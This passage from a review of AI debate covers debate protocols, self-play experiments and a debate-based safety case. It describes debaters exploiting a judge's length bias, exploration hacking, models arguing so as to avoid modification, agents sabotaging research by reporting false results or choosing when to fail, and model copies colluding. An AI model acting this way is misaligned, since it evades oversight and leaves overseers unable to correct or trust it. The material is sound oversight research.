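Bob saves 1/16 at the start by denying that the method is sound. But if he then estimates the papers correctly, his two sets of numbers contradict each other, and Alice collects 1/4. To stay consistent, he has to claim that at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the method, leaving at most 49 that do. Alice then picks a paper he has misjudged, and the judge corrects him. Rewards grow each round so that Bob loses more from one late contradiction than he can have gained from all his earlier lies.

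The paper's completeness theorem generalizes this. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim, and has a stable enough argument, she receives at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.

"Stable enough" has an exact meaning. A decomposition is ρ-stable if small errors about the subclaims can grow by a factor of at most ρ when the rule combines them. If Bob gives each subclaim's wrong answer a probability of at most ε, the combined result must satisfy

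P(wrong result) ≤ ρε

for every ε and for every way in which the errors might occur together.

Only the last condition changed. Under the 2025 definition, Bob's errors counted as small only if his estimate for each subclaim, given the answers already drawn for the earlier ones, was nearly right. That definition caused the error in the main theorem.

An example with three reports shows the difference between the two definitions. Suppose all three support a claim, and the claim is true if at least two of them are right. If Bob gives each report an independent 10% chance of being wrong, he implies a 2.8% chance that the majority is wrong. But he can also bundle the errors by saying there is a 15% chance that exactly two reports are wrong, with each pair equally likely. Each report still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the chance that the majority is wrong rises to 15%. The corrected definition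 counts these bundled errors and gives the argument a ρ of 1.5.

### A Bob who can't find the flaw

When Alice's claim is false, Bob has to keep her reward low without knowing where the flaw is. Suppose Alice says a program with 100 functions works. Both debaters know from a crash that exactly one function has a bug, but neither knows which. Bob says that each function is 99% likely to be correct and that exactly one is faulty. If Alice picks a function and says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so her average gain is zero. Her average gain is also zero if she says 99% is too high.

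The soundness theorem extends this to every strategy Alice could use. For each one, some Bob can hold her average reward below

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin as small as the developer likes. The smaller the margin, the more computation Bob needs. His estimates may be wrong, as long as Alice can't on average tell them apart from the truth. The theorem doesn't require Alice's argument to be stable, so she can't escape it by making a fragile one.

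The proof constructs Bob's estimates in steps, starting with all combinations of answers equally likely. Each step finds a test by which Alice's strategy could distinguish the estimates from the truth, then corrects them. These corrections require the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure in practice. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large.

Bob's size is a serious limit. The bound contains a factor of 2³ᵍ, where g is the number of subclaims per round (written q above), because Bob has to keep track of every combination of answers. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. With 99 papers, it is about 10⁸⁹. The example of the 99 papers illustrates why an honest Alice wins, but the soundness theorem is useful only if she splits each claim into a handful of parts.

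Together, the two theorems imply that Alice gains by being honest in a Stackelberg equilibrium where she commits first. Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim on all but 1% of questions, and has a stable argument on all but 1%. If the margins are small enough, she then answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly in every such equilibrium. Whether training reaches such an equilibrium is a separate question.

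Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explained the original version more plainly in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the discussion below it, a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of a model would.

### Sampling a robust argument

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a protocol that doesn't use Bob's probabilities or the growing rewards. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too delicate or picks a subclaim to pursue.

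1. Alice answers the main question.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If her answers don't combine to give the answer she has already stated, she loses.
3. Bob calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is greater than ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and Alice splits that one next.
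5. After d rounds, the judge decides the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer matches his.

Suppose Alice again says most of the 99 papers support the method, but this time she is lying and at most 49 do. If she says that two thirds support it, she must have lied about at least a sixth of the papers. When Bob samples from those two thirds, he finds a lie with probability (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4, which corresponds to ρ = 4. If she says that 50 papers support it, she may have lied about only one, and Bob can't be sure of finding it without checking all 50.

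| Papers Alice says support the method | Fewest lies she needs | ρ | Chance that Bob picks a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 26% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 11% |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 2% |

If Alice tells few lies, her argument is delicate and Bob can reject it for that reason. Making it robust requires more lies, so Bob is more likely to find one.

For a majority vote, Bob can sample evenly among the papers that supposedly support the claim. For other rules, he needs a more general calculation. Call a set of subclaims a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the result. Bob gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ of at least zero, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and makes the total weight as small as he can:

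ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

This smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's argument. With 66 supporting papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them, so Bob gives each paper a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.88. He then picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight.

If Alice's main answer is false, the subclaims she lied about form a sensitive block, because correcting all of them would correct the result. Their weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a lie with probability at least 1/ρ. The same argument applies in each round, so after d rounds he has caught her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

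With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is 1 in 64, so Bob needs 293 debates to catch one with 99% probability. He looks at one final statement in each debate, and a full tree with 99 subclaims per split has 99³ = 970,299 of them. If every split were as delicate as 50 papers out of 99, he would need about 576,000 debates, more than half the number of final statements in the tree.

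The corrected version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* shows that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. So the newer protocol accepts the same arguments, but its guarantee is stronger in two ways.

The newer protocol's guarantee applies to every question, so a false answer carries the same risk of detection whichever question it answers. Prover-estimator debate guarantees only that Alice is right on most questions of the kind she meets in training. A model that gave false answers to one question in a thousand could satisfy that guarantee, even if those were the questions that mattered most.

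The other improvement is in the solution concept. In prover-estimator debate, a strategy that lets Bob defeat one version of Alice may fail against another. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob uses the same strategy against every Alice, and an honest Alice with a stable argument beats every Bob. They therefore call honesty a dominant strategy for both players. This is only approximately true for Bob, because if he knew where the lie was, he would do better in a single debate by going straight to it. After several hundred debates, this advantage would almost disappear.

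### Whether Bob still has to be a rival

In this protocol, Bob works like an auditor who opens a few files at random. He needs only the combining rule and Alice's answers, and a computer program could do his sampling for him. He doesn't have to know whether any paper supports the method. The rival in the damages case, by contrast, was useful because he knew the facts and wanted to correct the judge.

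Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the rival and study a single AI system that has to convince a checker about a calculation that depends on many human judgements. If changing any small fraction ε of those judgements would not change the result, their protocol with the fewest human judgements needs a number proportional to 1/ε. Its guarantee holds against a liar with limited computing power. They require a complete description of the calculation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let Alice build her argument as the debate proceeds.

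Chen and colleagues also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such method can work for every calculation. If the result depends on every judgement being right, and nobody can predict one judgement from the others, the checker has to verify them all.

An informed rival is still valuable for these delicate calculations, if they are short enough to write out. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, and one bad step ruins it. Checking one step at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the error. Under the doubly-efficient rules, Bob reads all 10,000 steps and names the bad one, and the judge checks only that step.

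### A limit on what any rules can do

Li and colleagues prove that no other rules can do much better with the same argument, as long as the only way to learn a human judgement is to ask for it (black-box access). Their proof holds even when Bob is honest, he and the judge work together, and they see Alice's whole tree of subclaims before they start. They may then ask for m judgements about the final statements, choosing each one based on earlier answers.

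Even so, for any method they use, there are two sets of human judgements that give opposite answers to the main question but are hard to tell apart. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the method uses m judgements, its chance of accepting Alice's claim differs between the two cases by at most m/ρᵈ. A method that is right 99% of the time in both cases must accept the claim 99% of the time in one and 1% in the other, a difference of 0.98, so m must be at least 0.98ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 63 judgements. The protocol uses 293 debates, which is less than five times that number.

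This is because errors can be wherever the checkers seldom look. Suppose 66 papers seem to support a claim, and errors in 17 of them would overturn it. However Bob and the judge divide their attention, some group of 17 papers gets at most 17/66 of it, and all the errors could be in that group. At the next level, the errors within each of those 17 papers can also be in the parts that get little attention, so the difficulty multiplies from level to level.

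The limit applies to Bob and the judge together. Debaters who can predict what people would say may examine most of the statements, leaving the judge only the last disputed one. But if Bob has to consider 970,299 statements before naming one, his task is large even if the judge's is tiny.

The theorem also assumes that the final questions are all different and that the answer to one reveals nothing about the others. In the prime-number debate, the final answers follow from arithmetic, so Bob can avoid the search with his short proof. Human judgements have patterns too. A person who rejects one study because of its small sample will probably reject another for the same reason, and rules that used such patterns could need fewer questions. Chen and colleagues show that the checker needs only one answer if the answers follow a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that some of its values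 determine the rest. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could inspect the full workings of human judgement, as one can read a program's source code, but they leave open whether a weaker assumption would help.

### True claims with delicate arguments

These rules restore part of the guarantee that fails under obfuscation. If a true claim has a stable argument that Alice can produce, she can win without writing out all of it. A false claim no longer wins just because its flaw is hard to find. The judge can be as naive as the one in the damages case, because he only has to decide a single small question. But the guarantee is still weaker than economists' full revelation, which covers everything the advocates know, because Alice may know that a claim is true and have only a delicate argument for it.

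For example, a software program may work only if all 100 of its functions do, so an argument that checks them one by one has a sensitivity of 100. Under Li and colleagues' rules with ρ = 4, Alice loses at once, even if every function is correct. In prover-estimator debate, Bob can say that exactly one function is faulty and give each a 99% chance of being correct. With one round of splitting, Alice then receives only 0.01 for telling the truth, while a stable argument would guarantee her 0.06. Contracts can be just as sensitive to a single error, since a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

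Li and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that rests on many uncertain human judgements and would fail if one of them were wrong. Scientists who combine the results of many studies often apply a similar test by removing each study in turn to see whether the conclusion still holds. This reason for distrust is weaker for a mathematical proof, which can be certain even though one wrong step would break it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that future protocols might send mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and use debate only for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

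Alice can also make an argument more stable by collecting several pieces of evidence for each subclaim and taking a majority vote. If three independent reports are each 90% reliable, their majority is right about 97% of the time. If all three rely on the same faulty survey, the majority is no better than one report. The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, so someone has to establish that another way. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open how often people can find independent evidence.

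Barnes, who had run the 2019 debates, praised the technical work in the same discussion but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the obfuscation problem. She pointed out that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated. In her view, prover-estimator debate didn't solve the original examples, and its stability condition ruled out proofs and other arguments in which every step must hold. She hoped for a protocol that could recognize when debaters would be able to locate any flaw in an argument, and could then accept even a long and delicate one. Pfau, another participant, asked whether the result shouldn't count for more, since it shows that obfuscation need not let false claims win.

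Rejecting delicate arguments can also give Alice an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the method, so her claim is true by one paper. If she reports 50, Bob rejects her argument as too sensitive and she certainly loses. If she reports 66, her argument passes that test, and with one round of splitting Bob samples one of her 16 lies only 24% of the time. Repeating the debate would expose the exaggeration, but she would then lose with either count, so the rules would give her no reason to prefer the accurate one.

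## What zero-sum training does to the advocates' interests

Debate rules reward debaters for some moves and penalize them for others. Financial incentives like these work on a bus maker because he already wants money. A language model's reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust its weights, and nothing guarantees that the adjusted model will want more of it. The economists' theorem is about what advocates want, so a developer who sets opposed rewards still has to show that they produce opposed interests, and that the debaters then play well.

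### Rewards that meet the theorem's condition

Setting opposed rewards is the easy part of meeting Milgrom and Roberts's condition, which is that some advocate must prefer the right decision whenever the judge is about to make a wrong one. Suppose Alice claims that a bus is safe, Bob denies it, and the judge must side with one of them. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If the bus is unsafe and the judge sides with Alice, Bob would have received 1 more from the right verdict. The same is true of Alice if the bus is safe and the judge sides with Bob. The judge can make no other mistake, so the rewards meet the condition exactly.

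The advocates' interests are still opposed if the judge gives a graded verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a team at Google DeepMind asked an AI judge for its verdict eight times, then rewarded Alice with the share of votes she won and Bob with the rest. If Alice is right and wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and would gain by persuading the judge on the other two. The rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change the equilibria.

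Other changes to the rules do matter. If the judge has to choose between two answers and both are wrong, neither debater gains from telling him so, as with the town council whose two bus makers both had bad brakes. The developer can avoid this by having Alice give one answer and Bob attack it, so that the judge decides only whether that answer is right.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree with the answer instead, so both sides can win. The critic then doesn't have to argue for something it believes is false. But if a developer used those wins as rewards, a critic that had endorsed a wrong answer would lose reward by correcting a judge who accepted it.

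### What debaters have learned from self-play

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first experiment in which training debaters made a judge more accurate. Two copies of Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, debated questions about short stories. One was assigned the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong answer. Each debate had two rounds, and both copies spoke simultaneously in each round. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted.

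At each of one debater's turns, the researchers sampled two speeches and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. They then trained the model to prefer the speech that left the judge more confident in that debater's side. The model's estimated win rate against the other versions saved during training rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the researchers never rewarded accuracy.

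The same kind of training also made AIs more persuasive in consultancy, where a single AI argues to the judge for an assigned answer. The trained consultant won about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while trained consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters' success also carried over to a different judge much better than the consultants' did.

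The opponent's replies seem to have contributed little to this. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven of the nine points between the first row and the last, even though neither side had seen what the other wrote. One-turn debates, which leave no room for a reply, were as accurate as two-turn debates. The damages case also worked without either side having to answer the other. So the experiment supports the economists' account of competition better than it supports the claim that lies are harder to tell than to refute.

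By 2026 researchers were training much stronger models. In the Google DeepMind experiment, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and Alice soon solved a larger share. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure the results and to train one model for comparison.

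| Source of Alice's reward | Her best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The answer key | 77.3% |

Bob recovered about 45% of the accuracy Alice lost by being trained without an answer key, a small gain of two points. The researchers put more weight on the fact that the critic delayed the fall in accuracy after the peak by many steps. A developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training, so a longer-lasting peak is more useful than a slightly higher one.

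These results depended on a word limit. In early runs without one, Bob's critiques kept getting longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long critiques. A judge who rejects every answer gives Alice the same reward for right and wrong answers, so she can learn nothing from the reward. The advocates' rewards were perfectly opposed in those runs, but the judge did not meet the condition of deciding correctly on what he sees, and Bob had found it easier to exploit the judge than to find mistakes.

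Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but a critic whose objection takes 200 words now loses reward by making it. The researchers think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless the developer restrains them in a similar way.

Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. Alice's answers improved, but Bob learned to win with spurious objections. The Google DeepMind team suspects that the problems were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, and Wells and colleagues had held it back by limiting how long it could reason. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls preventing such exploitation an open challenge.

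Bob's incentive to find real mistakes also depends on what the judge does with them. Elasky and colleagues tested this without any training, using five pairs of a stronger debater and a weaker judge on programming problems and visual puzzles. In three pairs, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that counts right and wrong answers equally, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Adding a critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where the critics were no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tended to summarise their objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues say five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could run the same test on a judge before using it to assign rewards.

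### Whether a model wants what training rewards

A model that wins more debates after training has learned to do what wins in training, but it is harder to say whether it wants to win. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) offer more than one reading of an AI system's "preferences", which may be whatever training has reinforced or only a compact way of describing stable, consistent choices. They support the second reading with evidence that models' choices become more consistent as the models get larger. They also point out that, on either reading, the developer often doesn't know what the preferences are.

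Suppose that in every training debate, the true answer was also the one with more supporting quotations. Three models, one that prefers winning, one that prefers telling the truth and one that prefers quoting as much as possible, would have given much the same speeches and earned the same rewards. They would differ only later, on a question where many quotations support the wrong answer. Researchers call this problem goal misgeneralisation. Zero-sum rewards don't solve it, because it can arise even when the training rewards are correct.

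AISI describes a model that argues in a way meant to avoid modification, which has no counterpart in economics. Losing an order doesn't change what a bus maker wants, but losing a debate in training slightly changes the model. A model with an aim to protect might argue honestly and win, because training does little to alter behaviour that already earns a full reward. Such a model would look like a success until training stopped. AISI lists as an open question how a model's awareness of being trained affects the debate game.

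The Google DeepMind experiment is somewhat reassuring about a simpler version of the problem. The researchers started some runs with prompts that told the model to behave badly, and the training rewards still raised accuracy, more so with debate than without. But a model that follows a bad instruction isn't hiding anything and has no reason to protect the instruction from training. The result shows that reward can overcome a prompt, which is much weaker than showing that it can overcome an aim the model acts to preserve.

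Even a debater that wants to win may have other aims. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that transcripts leading to the same correct verdict can differ in what else they convey.

### A safety case with four claims

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI agent that does AI research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by reporting false results.

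| Claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game | Training gets stuck at a poor solution, or the model avoids moves that would have won |
| In any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong only rarely | Obfuscated arguments win, some truths have no argument that people can follow, or the judges make systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low once the agent is in use | The agent behaves differently after training, and retraining comes too late |
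| An agent with so few errors can't do unacceptable harm | A few well-chosen errors are enough, or errors from separate runs add up |

The equilibrium in the first claim is between sets of weights, not between moves in a single debate. At this equilibrium, neither debater can raise its average reward by switching to any other weights. A developer can see when training has stopped producing gains, but that shows only that small changes to the weights no longer help, and a large change might still help a lot.

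Little theory addresses this gap. Computers can quickly solve Stackelberg games whose strategies can all be listed in a table, and the sketch offers this as weak evidence that training could find an equilibrium. But a debate between language models has too many strategies to list.

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also depends on the kind of equilibrium. It requires Alice to commit first, whereas self-play usually trains both debaters at once. A developer might approximate this order by giving Bob many updates for each of Alice's, but when both roles share one set of weights, every update to Bob also changes Alice. The Google DeepMind team had to cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by three quarters to keep their two-player training stable.

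Training can also miss an equilibrium because the model never tries the moves that lead to it. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model does. Suppose Bob knows a counterargument that would nearly always win, but uses it in one debate in a million. In 100,000 training debates, the chance that he uses it at all is less than 10%. Researchers call it exploration hacking if Bob holds the counterargument back to keep training from reinforcing it, perhaps because he doesn't want people to learn of it.

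The safety case therefore needs what the sketch calls exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to stop training Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't relying on Bob to hold back. Another is to sample many answers from a trusted model and see how much reward the best one earns. The sketch says nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and calls this a major gap. It still favours this approach over detecting bad intentions directly, because the reward a model misses can at least be defined. But exploration is useful only if the reward is right, because if the judge favours length, a debater that explores more will discover sooner that long critiques win.

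For the second claim, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows up every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each. The developer has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure and that the procedure's answers are nearly always true. The second condition could fail even if nobody obfuscates. The right answer may rest on experience that nobody can turn into an argument, or a debater may shift the meaning of a word between subclaims, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to catch the shift.

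Continued training supports the third claim. The developer keeps running debates about the agent's actions after release and regularly updates the model, so the pressure towards honesty continues.

The fourth claim depends partly on how many bad actions fall in a single run. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes at least ten bad actions in the same run. If bad actions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about 1 in 9 million. But the agent could also behave perfectly for 99 runs and take 100 bad actions in the next, which is ten times as many as sabotage takes, with the same average error rate. Because the agent can choose when to fail, the developer has to limit how bad any single run can be, as well as the average. The sketch concludes that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

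### Rivals that are copies of one model

Coordination between the debaters could undo all of this. Within a single debate, though, they have no reward incentive to coordinate, because their two rewards always add up to 1 and no agreement can increase both.

That assumes each copy cares only about its own reward. A copy that counted its twin's reward as its own would get a total of 1 whatever the judge decided, so it would be as indifferent to the outcome as the defendant whose insurer pays. The usual training method discourages this. The Google DeepMind team, for example, sampled several replies from the same point in a debate and scored each by the reward of the player who made it. If a player lost on purpose, its reply would score badly, even though the other player gained as much as it lost.

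Copies might still share an aim unrelated to the score, such as getting a particular false answer accepted or avoiding modification. They could act on it without exchanging messages, because two copies in the same situation may reach the same decision. The safety-case sketch raises this possibility for separate runs of its agent. The sketch also considers collusion with the judge, since a model trained to imitate human judges would decide most training debates. AISI asks how to define the independence that such methods rely on. It adds that AI systems may be able to make credible commitments by showing each other their code or reasoning, which people can't do.

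Economists have studied collusion between advocates who can talk but can't make binding promises. Vaccari's *Efficient Communication in Organizations* compares ways of consulting people who can lie at a cost. He calls an arrangement efficient if the decision is always right and nobody lies. He considers only simple arrangements, which differ in how many people the decision maker consults, whether their interests agree, and whether they speak in private or in turn and in public. Of these, only public advocacy, in which opposed advocates speak in turn and in public, is both efficient and proof against collusion.

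The other arrangements fail. A lone dealer will exaggerate when his bus is only slightly worse than the old one. Two dealers who both want the sale can keep each other honest if the council rejects the bus whenever their reports differ, but they can agree on a lie if they talk beforehand. Letting one dealer hear the other doesn't help, because they still want the same thing.

Public advocacy works because the council can make the second speaker prove his case. In the bus example, the dealer and the garage each gain 3 from winning and lose 1 for every point by which they misstate the score. The dealer speaks first. If he reports a score below zero, the council keeps its old bus. If he reports zero or more, the council buys the new one unless the garage reports −3 or lower.

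Suppose the true score is −1. If the dealer lies, the garage can report −3, which loses it 2 but gains it 3. The dealer foresees this and tells the truth, so the garage has nothing to correct. If the true score is +1, the garage would lose 4 by reporting −3, more than it could gain, so it doesn't. In both cases nobody lies and the council decides correctly.

Self-play debate has the right outward form, but it doesn't meet all of Vaccari's assumptions.

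| Vaccari's assumption | In self-play debate |
|---|---|
| Two possible decisions | Holds when the judge accepts or rejects one answer |
| The second advocate hears the first | Holds when a critic replies to a finished answer, but not when both speak at once |
| Opposed interests | Holds for the rewards, perhaps not for what the models want |
| Both advocates know the truth | Holds only for what the model can work out |
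| A larger lie costs more | Fails unless the developer adds checks or penalties |
| The decision maker demands enough from the second speaker | The judge has to learn the rule |

The most serious gap concerns what an advocate loses by lying. Vaccari notes that when advocates lose nothing by lying, no arrangement is efficient. The garage's report of −3 persuades the council only because, if the bus were good, the garage would lose more by sending that report than it could gain. A debater needs a signal that is similarly hard to fake. A refutation that the judge can check would do, such as an input that makes a program fail, but an eloquent objection would not, because it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true.

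Vaccari's result is also weaker than the one about verifiable claims. He proves that public advocacy has an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, but he does not rule out others in which someone is dishonest. When claims are verifiable and the advocates' interests are opposed, no equilibrium leads to a wrong decision.

### Coupling rewards when interests are unknown

A developer can sometimes use rewards to cancel out two models' biases without knowing what those biases are. Bergemann and colleagues show how in a setting where two AI agents each take an action. The human wants both actions to equal the true state, which both agents can see. Left alone, each agent would choose the true state plus its own bias. The human doesn't know the biases, but she knows a rule that relates them, under which a higher bias in one agent always goes with a lower bias in the other.

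Suppose two AI assessors have to estimate the plaintiff's loss, which is 6. One has a bias of +2 and the other of −2, so they prefer to report 8 and 4. The human knows only that the biases are equal and opposite. Each assessor's payoff already falls by the square of the distance between its report and the one it prefers. The human subtracts a further 4.5 times the square of the difference between the two reports from each payoff. In the only equilibrium they report 6.2 and 5.8, and a larger multiplier would bring the reports closer still.

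In general, the penalty is more than a charge for disagreement. With reports a₁ and a₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, Bergemann and colleagues design the rewards so that in equilibrium

a₂ − a₁ = η(b₂ − b₁),

where η is a small positive number that the human chooses. The gap between the reports therefore reveals the gap between the biases. Because the human knows the rule that connects them, she can set the rewards in advance so that each possible gap brings exactly the right correction for each agent. Each report ends up wrong by half the gap, and the human can make the gap as small as she likes. If the second bias were always half the size of the first and in the opposite direction, for example, she would have to penalise the first agent about twice as heavily.

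This setting is almost the reverse of zero-sum training. The agents' biases are already opposed and both agents lose if they disagree, whereas a debate developer creates opposed interests by rewarding one side for the other's loss.

The method depends on the human knowing the rule. Suppose she believes that the biases are equal and opposite when they are really +2 and −1. The same penalty then produces reports of 6.65 and 6.35, and a larger penalty moves both assessors toward 6.5, although the true value is 6. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that real biases may follow no such rule, and they leave open how to couple rewards in that case. They also assume that the agents respond to the rewards as intended and reach the equilibrium, and debate training has to justify the same assumptions.

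Copies of one model are a particularly bad fit because they are likely to share their biases. If both assessors have a bias of +2, both report 8, and a penalty for disagreement does not apply.

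## Which of the judge's errors competition corrects

Even if training produces a debater that tries to correct the judge whenever he is about to go wrong, whether it can succeed depends on the kind of mistake. The judge may be missing a fact, or he may have every fact and draw the wrong conclusion. The economists' proof covers only missing facts, because it assumes that a judge who knows the true state decides correctly.

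### Missing facts and misread facts

Suppose Alice is trying to sell the town council a bus. She shows a certificate that it passed its brake test in March. Bob then shows a certificate that it failed the same test in June. The naive council had never asked whether there was a later test, but it didn't need to, because Bob had a reason to mention it.

In another debate, Alice wants the council to scrap a bus. "The warning sensor goes off on 90% of buses with faulty brakes," she says, "and it went off on this one." Bob replies, "Only one bus in 100 has faulty brakes, and the sensor also goes off on one in ten buses with good brakes." Both are telling the truth. Out of 1,000 buses, the sensor would go off on 9 of the 10 with faulty brakes and on 99 of the 990 with good brakes, so the chance that this bus has faulty brakes is 9 in 108, or about 8%. But the council remembers the 90% and scraps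 the bus.

In the economists' model, Bob can do nothing more, since he and Alice have already proved every relevant fact. In a real debate he could explain the calculation, and some councillors would follow it. But the theorem doesn't establish how often an explanation works, and with some errors there is nothing to explain. If the council always believes the longer speech, Bob's best reply is to talk for longer, and Alice can do the same in support of a false claim.

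Experiments that compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one advocate, help to show which errors a rival corrects. If the judge can't see the evidence, debate may do better simply because a second advocate brings him more of it. If he can see all the evidence from the start, any gain has to come from his noticing or understanding it better.

### When only the advocates can see the evidence

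The early experiments used hard questions about long texts. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer such questions, according to a review by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues hid the text from the judge and let the debaters quote from it. When people argued, judges were right after 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The researchers estimated that no judge could have done better than 92.5%. When language models argued, debate lost its advantage, and judges were right after 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. The models quoted less than half as densely as people did, and about a third of what they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. They were also much worse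 than people at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, which made their consultancies less likely to mislead judges.

With better debaters, debate again outperformed consultancy. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), people judged arguments by language models and chose the wrong answer in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. The researchers then examined why each of the 161 wrong verdicts occurred. In consultancies, the most common cause was that the judge failed to extract the key evidence. In debates, it was usually that the honest debater had argued badly, mainly by choosing poor quotations. So even the errors that remained under debate were mostly failures to show the judge the right evidence.

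Debate helped less when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Elasky and colleagues note that its advantage weakened in earlier experiments when judges could read the passage, which suggests that debaters had helped partly by finding evidence. In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues had weak language models judge stronger ones on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. They found smaller gains over consultancy than the experiments with hidden passages had. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that study, when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer the question alone. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

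The models in these experiments are now several generations old. With Elasky and colleagues' newer models, a critic helped in three of five pairs even though the judge could see all the evidence, and it didn't make the judge much more likely to reject right answers. On programming problems, for example, the critic could name an input that made the program fail, which the judge hadn't thought of despite seeing the program. A rival can therefore help when the judge has overlooked something in the evidence, as well as when evidence has been left out, provided that the judge checks what the rival points to.

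In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, nearly all of the critic's benefit came from its first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* provides more evidence that rebuttals help. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their debaters, so their critics had less reason to mislead the judge. A reply may matter more once training has taught Bob how easily he can sway the verdict.

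### People who already have an opinion

A judge who starts with a false belief may misread good evidence, so experiments on contested claims are closer to the case of the council that misunderstood the sensor. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. The judges were 68 people recruited online, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. The AI advocates could cite reference sources and take questions from the judges.

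Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Most of the difference came from judges with mainstream views, who were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among the sceptics, the gap was only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

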